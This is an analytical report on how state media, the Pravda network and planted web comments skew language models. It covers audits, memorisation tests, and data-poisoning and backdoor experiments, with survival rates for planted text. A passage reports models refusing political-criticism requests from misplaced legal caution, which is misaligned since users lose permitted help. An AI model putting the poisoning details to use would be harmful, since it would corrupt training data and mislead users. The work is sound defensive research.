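CulturaX is an open corpus, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have filtered out the state text before training. In their second study, Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether commercial models could reproduce it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the original.

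The five models, from the GPT and Claude families, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the phrases from ordinary web text. The state phrases were also harder to predict by a standard statistical measure, so the models didn't complete them just because they were easy to guess.

The researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often, so the 10% figure does not measure the share of Chinese state media that a model has memorised. Official slogans also appear on many sites, so a correct ending does not show which site the phrase came from. The test is good evidence that the companies did not filter this wording out, but no evidence that the wording affects the models' opinions, since a model can reproduce a slogan without being biased towards its message.

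### Adding state news to a model

The third study tested the effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news. To find out whether scripted news has any special effect, they trained a second version on other news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on a sample of CulturaX without the state-coordinated text. They then gave all three versions the same English post-training.

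The researchers asked each version 144 political questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally favourable.

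All three corpora raised the rate, so some of the effect may come from training on more Chinese text. Scripted news raised it most, even compared with the other state-controlled news, so the choice of topics can't be the whole explanation. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The answer from the version trained on general web text was yes, the same as the original model's. The answer after training on unscripted news was that the system is a hybrid, and after training on scripted news it was that China is a democratic country.

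This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and measured the result, so the causal argument rests mostly on it. But its extra training stage was quite unlike ordinary training. Every document in that stage was of the chosen type, whereas state-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The scripted news also came last in training, and Waight and colleagues note that later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. The 80% win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

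The researchers got similar results from Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The experiment shows that this text can push a model in the expected direction. It is still unknown how far the text pushes a model when it makes up a much smaller share of the training data, as it does in commercial training.

### Asking the same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and it had some effect on answers in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

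Outsiders can check this without seeing any training data. They don't need an old reference model either, because the English answer serves as the comparison. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question in both languages and translated each answer into the other language, so judges could read both answers in one language without knowing which had come from the Chinese question.

Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although they often leaned clearly one way or the other on individual questions. In a larger test with a language model as judge, answers in Chinese also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

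The larger test covered four models, and the gap persisted in the more capable ones. The Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. For GPT-3.5 it won 72.6%, and for GPT-4o 84.0%.

At least part of the gap could arise without state influence, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues accept that their main task is to separate this difference in opinion from the effect of state media. The comparison of scripted and unscripted news helps, but it concerns a different model. The method also can't show which language is skewed. English text has slants of its own, and a gap of the same size would appear if the English answers were too harsh.

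The fifth study tested whether ordinary users would encounter the same difference. The researchers collected 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Because the researchers selected the prompts by subject, the result doesn't show how often users encounter the problem. They estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those in their sample were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant could end up in text that users pass on.

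### Beyond China

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues repeated the language comparison for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This criterion includes Vietnamese and Turkmen but excludes Spanish. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

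In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about the same or less favorable. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply make models more polite about everyone. The pattern remained when the researchers compared against Spanish instead of English and when they used other measures of press freedom.

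This is still a correlation across 37 countries that differ in many ways. All six countries in the freest group are Nordic or Baltic, while the six in the least free group include India, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Wealth, the amount of text online and the quality of machine translation could all contribute to the pattern. A free press might also be unusually negative, which could explain some of it, and the researchers cite earlier work on competition between news outlets in support of this possibility.

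In a smaller test on vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health authorities also influence models' answers, particularly in languages spoken mostly in one country.

A model can also become less critical of a government for reasons that have little to do with state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism, including protest flyers, aimed at leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about the five freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the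 monarch.

The refusals look more like misplaced caution about the law than an opinion absorbed from slanted articles, and may come from post-training. Two of the ten models refused none of the requests, so refusal isn't inevitable. Removing state media from the training data would probably do little to reduce the refusals.

### How well the chain holds

Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other, possibly more benign, explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They also describe the argument as cumulative in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers published by Good Authority.

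The researchers could not train a large commercial model twice, once with the state-coordinated text and once without it, to see whether removing the text shrank the gap between languages. This would cost too much, and companies keep their training methods secret. Without that experiment, their case is fairly strong that state media pushes models in the government's direction, but much weaker on how much of the gap it causes.

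The influence the researchers describe was probably unintended, unlike the suspected deliberate seeding by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. In their Good Authority article, however, they expect governments to try to influence models on purpose in future, if they aren't already doing so.

### Newer models and a blind spot

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated them on newer ones for the project's website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and a panel of six language models judged the answers. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again shows that, across the 37 countries overall, less press freedom goes with more favourable answers in the national language.

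The researchers changed some of the methods, so the old and new percentages aren't directly comparable. In the original audits, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The new audits drop any question that a model refused in either language, which removes 33.6% of the 37-country questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the results for the models that refuse most may be misleading.

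Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. *Memorization Evidence* now accepts the correct ending anywhere in a model's reply, and applies this looser rule to old and new models alike. But only the new models received an instruction to continue the text without comment. Some of the increase may come from that instruction, although larger models generally do memorise more.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly favourable to China, and described the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Yet it scored 0.59 on questions about China, where 0.5 would mean no difference between Chinese and English, so the score alone would make it look like one of the more balanced models. A company could produce the same false reassurance by translating every question into one language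 behind the scenes, which would remove the difference between languages but not the skew.

*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared models with each other as well as with themselves. It treated each model in each language as a separate player and ranked all 18 from paired comparisons, much as chess ratings rank players from their games. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. This method detects a model that differs from the others, but the models that make up the average may have learned from the same crawls. If they all lean the same way to the same degree in every language, neither comparison will reveal it.

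## The Pravda network: propaganda published for crawlers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that copy and translate pro-Russian material. Unlike RT and Xinhua, which publish for readers, the network has hardly any readers, and several research groups think it publishes for crawlers instead. Their case rests partly on inference. Most of the evidence for the network's success concerns what chatbots find when they search the web rather than what they learned in training.

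### Millions of articles, few readers

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described the Pravda network in February 2024, when it knew of five domains, all aimed at Europe. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains belonging to 97 distinct sites. According to its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), most of the sites target a country, while others target a language, NATO or a head of state such as Emmanuel Macron. The network publishes only copied material, which its software takes from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS and from Telegram channels, translates and posts across many sites. According to InfoRadar (2025), a publication of the Romanian defence ministry, VIGINUM found that a Russian company based in occupied Crimea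 maintains the sites.

To estimate the network's output, the American Sunlight Project picked ten sites at random and counted 2,134 articles published in 48 hours. Scaled up to 97 sites and a full year, this gave more than 3.6 million articles. The estimate is rough because a single site in Serbian supplied over half the sample. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the other ten combined. The researchers therefore think their figure is too low.

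A direct count points to a similar scale. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company Check First built a dashboard that tracks the network. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* puts the total at more than 3.7 million articles.

Very few people see the Pravda network's sites. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and the machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS.

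### Who the articles are for

From this, the American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience is automated, made up of search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect training text. It used the name "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb it and repeat its claims. This is a form of data poisoning, although other researchers also use "LLM grooming" for pages meant to turn up when a chatbot searches the web.

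The intention to reach crawlers is inferred from the network's volume, broken pages and lack of visitors. The American Sunlight Project offers two other explanations that could be true at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across their claims somewhere, or they may want a claim to seem to come from several independent sources, since people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly. The evidence would also fit a contractor who is paid by the article and doesn't care who reads it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

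The American Sunlight Project also cites timing as evidence, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But a footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so I wouldn't give the timing much weight.

The one explicit statement of the idea comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote him telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not that the people who run the Pravda network had it in mind.

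It is still reasonable to guess that a site with 955 visits a month is meant for some kind of automated audience. But a site built to rank well in ordinary search engines would look much the same.

### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot can pick up a Pravda story in training or through live search, also called retrieval, where it looks up pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. The influence of a story learned in training lasts as long as the model does. Through retrieval, even a model with no skew can repeat a false claim. If the chatbot's operator blocks the site, its pages stop appearing in search at once, but the block doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

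Search and training also leave different traces. A link to a Pravda page usually means that the chatbot found it by search, because a model doesn't keep a record of where it learned something. To test for an effect of training, an auditor has to turn search off and see what the model produces on its own.

Audits that count citations therefore measure what a chatbot's search finds. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (DFRLab, 2025) found Pravda material in ChatGPT and Gemini answers that did not mention the network's links to Russia. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined how often four chatbots turned up Russian state media. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, chose to count citations because there is no agreed standard for measuring bias. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned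 outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) also examined what chatbots cite. None of these four studies can show whether a model has acquired a skew.

Pravda material can also reach training data when other people repeat it. The DFRLab study of citations found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), identified 919 outside sites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Some of the linking pages may have criticised the article, but others may have repeated its claim, and a blocklist of Pravda addresses would miss them.

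### What reached Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, gives more direct evidence about training because DFRLab searched Common Crawl itself. The whole archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. DFRLab thinks the crawler began fetching more pages because the value it assigned to the site had risen.

An auditor with a complete list of the network's addresses could have seen this increase by comparing successive crawls. By mid-2024 the network had moved from separate domains to subdomains of one shared domain, so a search for only the new address would miss anything archived under the old ones. If DFRLab searched that way, its figure of 37 is too low.

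Even 40,000 pages would make up only about one page in 50,000 of a single crawl the size of the August 2026 release. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not measure any such effect. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that result concerned backdoors.

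DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned propaganda from the web by giving it the opening of a known article to complete. Waight and colleagues ran a similar test on Chinese phrases. DFRLab used the base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023.

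The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. DFRLab concludes that a page can be in a crawl without getting into a model's training data. That is true, since Meta filters its data, but the test doesn't establish that it happened here. Models mostly memorise text they have seen many times, so the Doppelgänger pages could have been in the training data and still not be recoverable. A failed completion is therefore only weak evidence that a model didn't see the text. A successful completion is good evidence that it did, but doesn't identify the source, as with the Chinese phrases.

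The test was inconclusive about the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer. DFRLab used the model anyway because developers rarely release base models of that size. Its evidence supports the statement that training data "has already been compromised" for RT, but for Pravda it shows only that the articles are in a public archive that developers draw from.

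DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that, according to Google, distribute Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages, but the several that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with a script that runs in the visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. An auditor who only counted addresses would therefore overestimate how much Glassbridge text was in the training data.

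Paid press releases on the same sites did survive, because they don't depend on the script. Llama almost reproduced one in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies send press releases to many outlets at once, so the model may well have learned that one elsewhere.

### Why the audits disagree

The best-known figure about the network comes from Sadeghi and Blachez at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025 they reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network 33% of the time. They asked the chatbots about 15 false claims, each in three different styles, and collected 450 responses. According to InfoRadar's full breakdown, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%.

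Later audits found anything from 5% to about 70%:

| Audit | Questions | Responses | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three styles | 450 from ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim | Mostly search |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13, based on Kremlin claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda | Mostly search |
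| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked in two styles | 180 from six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly | Mostly search |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Chosen for sparse coverage | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim | Mostly search |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with propaganda | Search, training or both |

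I put "mostly" in the table because a chatbot with search turned on still relies on its training to judge what it finds. In NewsGuard's audit, seven of the ten chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data". The dates also suggest that the articles reached chatbots mostly through search. If DFRLab's count is right, Common Crawl held only a few dozen English Pravda articles in November 2024, so chatbots tested around the start of 2025 can hardly have learned much from them there. According to the American Sunlight Project, NewsGuard had already found a rate of 31.8% for Russian disinformation in June 2024, before most of the Pravda pages entered the archive.

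On one day in April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 responses supported a false claim. Thirty-four responses cited a Pravda site, but just four of those used the link to support the claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, while the rest treated Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

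The results also show that repeating a false claim and citing Pravda are separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses that cited Pravda. Someone who counted only citations would have rated Gemini as one of the safest of the four chatbots.

Alyukov and colleagues give several reasons for distrusting NewsGuard's higher figure. NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules. Some of the questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and the scoring did not separate claims that a chatbot endorsed from claims it repeated while flagging them as disinformation. But their own study is also small. Repeating a question four times added little because three of the four chatbots gave almost the same answers every time, so the 416 responses contain much less information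 than 416 independent ones would.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes a much larger audit. Software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and put them to five leading models. The answers agreed with propaganda less than 10% of the time on questions drawn from propaganda, and less often still on the ordinary questions. When a model presented the Kremlin's view, it questioned that view more than half the time. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

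Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. I don't think this explains the gap, because a small sample makes a rate less certain but doesn't push it upwards. If NewsGuard's 450 responses had been independent, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because there were only 15 claims. The choice of questions is a better explanation. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), the preprint of the same study, also criticises this choice in its abstract. NewsGuard asked only about claims it already knew to be false and in circulation, so its result shows how chatbots handle that sort of question but is weak evidence of how often users meet propaganda.

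The chatbots may have improved as well. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested how six chatbots with web access handled claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. They clearly debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 33%. NPR also gave the same questions to search engines, and the first page of results left a false claim wholly unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

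Greene and Shapiro's ordinary questions are the most useful evidence here about slow skewing, because a skew should show up in answers to people who aren't asking about propaganda. The models rarely agreed with known Kremlin narratives on these questions, which is reassuring. But the audit counted only such agreement and did not compare the models with older ones, so it could have missed a small, general shift in Russia's favour.

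### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues think the main problem is data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for one of these subjects finds only the unreliable pages. To test this, they sorted their questions. Three were about broad claims that the press had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five copied specific details from Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard.

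The broad questions produced no Pravda citations in 96 responses, the specific questions produced 20 in 160, and NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, so they favour data voids as the explanation.

This is good evidence about search, though it rests on only three broad questions. It doesn't count against grooming through training, because a model that had learned the network's claims could repeat them without citing anything. The two explanations are also compatible, since a campaign can target a gap or create one. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such a campaign, but note that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media have covered the subject. A campaign aimed at gaps would probably concentrate on subjects with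 little other coverage.

Invented events usually have no reliable coverage to contradict them, because newspapers don't normally report that something hasn't happened. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian sources falsely said Russia had captured. The researchers asked Mistral Large about it eight times. The model sometimes stated the capture as fact, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and sometimes found no evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

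Across all the contested claims in the GDI test, Mistral and Claude each repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, counting those that named the source or expressed doubt. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all answers. These rates are high for leading models in late 2026, but the researchers picked the questions because reliable coverage was missing, so GDI's results and the low rates Greene and Shapiro found can both be accurate.

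Blocking the offending sites may help less than expected. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The same claims were probably available on sites that weren't on the list, though the sample is too small to prove that the list was useless.

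Gaps in coverage should matter in training as well. The 40,000 archived Pravda pages are a negligible part of the English web, but they could be most of a model's training text about an invented village battle. Repeating an article helps the network less, at least when developers remove duplicates. If thirty Pravda sites carry the same English article, deduplication of the kind used for Olmo 3 would leave one copy.

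Filling the gap with reliable articles helps both when a model searches the web and when it is trained. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Crawlers must first be able to collect these articles, but many of the reputable news sites that publish them now block AI crawlers.

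## Planted web comments: how many reach training and what they change

The Pravda network publishes on its own sites, so a developer with a list of their addresses can block them. Planted comments appear on other people's sites, often under sound articles, and blocking those addresses would remove the articles too. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in training data, then trained models to test their effect.

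### From the comment section to the corpus

Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each term applies only to the pages that passed the one before. For the first term, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments on stored pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction software that Olmo 3's developers had used. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

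Most of the loss comes at the third step, filtering. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. The researchers also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mainly on the page around it, because the filters score whole documents regardless of who wrote each paragraph.

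Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a curated corpus with far fewer documents. The number of pages with planted comments would therefore be much more than twice the number of Wikipedia documents, assuming an attacker had commented on every page that has comments. However, each of those pages would contain only about 40 planted words, whereas the whole of a Wikipedia article comes from Wikipedia.

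The researchers tested posting only on their own test sites, because a live experiment could have harmed the people who use and run real websites. Their estimate therefore leaves out much of what stops unwanted comments in practice, such as moderators and spam filters. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that accepted comments without an account. Counting just those pages would cut the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The estimate also depends on Dolma 3's filters, and another developer's filters might let through more or less.

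Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements when they checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty because a script has to load their contents, which is also why the Glassbridge articles were missing. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but about three quarters held isolated frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The few slots that did contain text had none written by an advertiser.

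This applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, which are ordinary text on the page and would presumably enter a crawl as easily as the paid press releases that DFRLab found.

### What the planted text did to small models

To measure the effect of planted text that reaches the training data, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. It made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then post-trained each model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text.

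They scored each model on 20 comparisons per pair that it had not seen in training. The score is how often the model preferred the favoured company in the name-swapping test that Zhang and colleagues had used for printers. At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean base model scored 52.5% and the one trained with 0.001% planted text scored 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points. After post-training, the two models scored 51.3% and 53.6%, so the shift fell to 2.3 points. The table gives the shifts, in percentage points, at the lowest and highest poison rates.

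| Model size | 0.001% planted, base model | 0.001% planted, after post-training | 0.1% planted, base model | 0.1% planted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lowest rate in the experiment, 0.001%, would be 59 million tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, or roughly 1.2 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. At their survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 30 million comments to get that many into the corpus. A crawl the size of the August 2026 release would have only about 73 million pages with comments. If the effect depends on the planted comments' share of the training text, an attack on a large model would take an enormous campaign even at this rate.

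### How much survives post-training

Post-training removed about four fifths of the 11.2-point shift, although its data was not designed to correct these preferences. At the highest poison rate, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3B model about 14%. In the two largest models, the shift after post-training was between 0.9 and 3.3 points at every poison rate, so increasing the planted text a hundredfold made no clear difference. Shifts that small are hard to distinguish from noise with 20 questions per pair, although all six shifts were in the planted direction.

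These results suggest that poisoned pretraining doesn't permanently change a model, but the way the researchers tested the models makes the results slightly less reassuring. They gave each base model its questions in the same layout as the planted text, and each post-trained model its questions in a chat layout. Some of the drop may come from the change of layout, in which case part of the preference is still in the model. That would matter little to someone using the chatbot, but it could matter to a company that trains the model further for another purpose.

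The layout of the planted text matters too. The table's figures come from text formatted as a labelled conversation, which Graf and colleagues say a developer could easily filter out. When they planted the same kind of claim without labels, at the 0.1% rate, it moved the 1.3B base model almost as far, by 18.2 points, but after post-training the shift was −0.3 points.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found a more persistent effect than Graf and colleagues later did. Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Zhang and colleagues added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. After both stages, models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The effect had no clear relation to model size.

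A larger dose probably doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.1%, but they planted 100 comparisons. If they divided the text evenly, each comparison got about 0.001% of the training data, the same as the lowest rate in the newer experiment. The two teams did use different post-training data and train for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, or about 14 per parameter for the largest, while Graf and colleagues trained all of theirs on about 40 per parameter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may have hidden any effect of model size.

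Their paper is also the source of a widely quoted claim that poisoning persists at a rate of 0.001%. They tested that rate only for the backdoor that produces gibberish, so the result doesn't show how little text would leave a lasting preference.

Triggered behaviour seems to survive post-training better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in a 4-billion-parameter model, again at 0.1%. It worked in 22.5% of tests after supervised fine-tuning and still in 20.0% after DPO and reinforcement learning, counting a test as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. These results come from a single training run. Triggered behaviour may last longer because ordinary post-training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to change its response to it.

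### Larger models and later training

The trend in the table favors defenders, but the table only covers models up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some reason to expect the trend to continue, because it found that larger models needed fewer examples to correct untruthful answers and risky tendencies. However, those corrections were deliberate, whereas post-training would correct a preference for Citroen only by accident.

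In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) found that a small share of biased examples had more effect on a 3-billion-parameter model than on a 1-billion-parameter one. But they added the examples during fine-tuning and used a dialect of English as the trigger, so their result may apply more to backdoors than to skews.

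*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is more relevant because it involves no trigger. It reports that writing about AI in the pretraining data affected how the models behaved, that the effect lasted through post-training, and that further routine fine-tuning did not change it much. So post-training doesn't remove everything a model absorbs from ordinary text. The Llama model that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state news also kept its slant through English post-training, though that news was concentrated at the end of its pretraining. A preference between two car makers may be easier to remove than a general tendency, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

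Commercial developers also go well beyond supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages can change which brands a model recommends. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tracked brand preferences through three open training pipelines, using models that nobody had poisoned. Parikh gave each version a short list of brands and asked which it would pick, comparing the market leader with the brand that most current chatbots recommend. Supervised fine-tuning mostly had little effect on the choice, but DPO shifted it towards the chatbots' usual recommendation by 11 to 24 points.

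DPO created new brand preferences with almost no text about brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers from Olmo 3's preference data, Parikh found only three in which the better answer named the recommended brand in response to a request for advice. These preferences may come from the models that judged which answers were better, but Parikh doesn't know exactly how they arise.

A stage that can move brand preferences that far could wipe out a planted preference or strengthen it. It also complicates any audit, because if a tester finds that a chatbot favours Citroen, the cause could be planted comments or the preferences of the model that graded its answers. Comparing the developer's saved versions from before and after each stage would help to separate these causes, since DPO didn't create a preference that was already in the base model.

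### Why 250 documents may not be enough for a skew

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which the researchers trained 72 models. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The team also halved and doubled the clean data for two of the sizes. This made little difference, so the result doesn't depend only on larger models learning faster.

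Graf and colleagues take their benchmark of 250 poisoned documents from an earlier team's backdoor experiments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. But the earlier team's documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, more than 30 times the length of a planted comment, and every behaviour the team tested had a trigger. The team warned that other behaviours might need different amounts of data, and it did not test whether its backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

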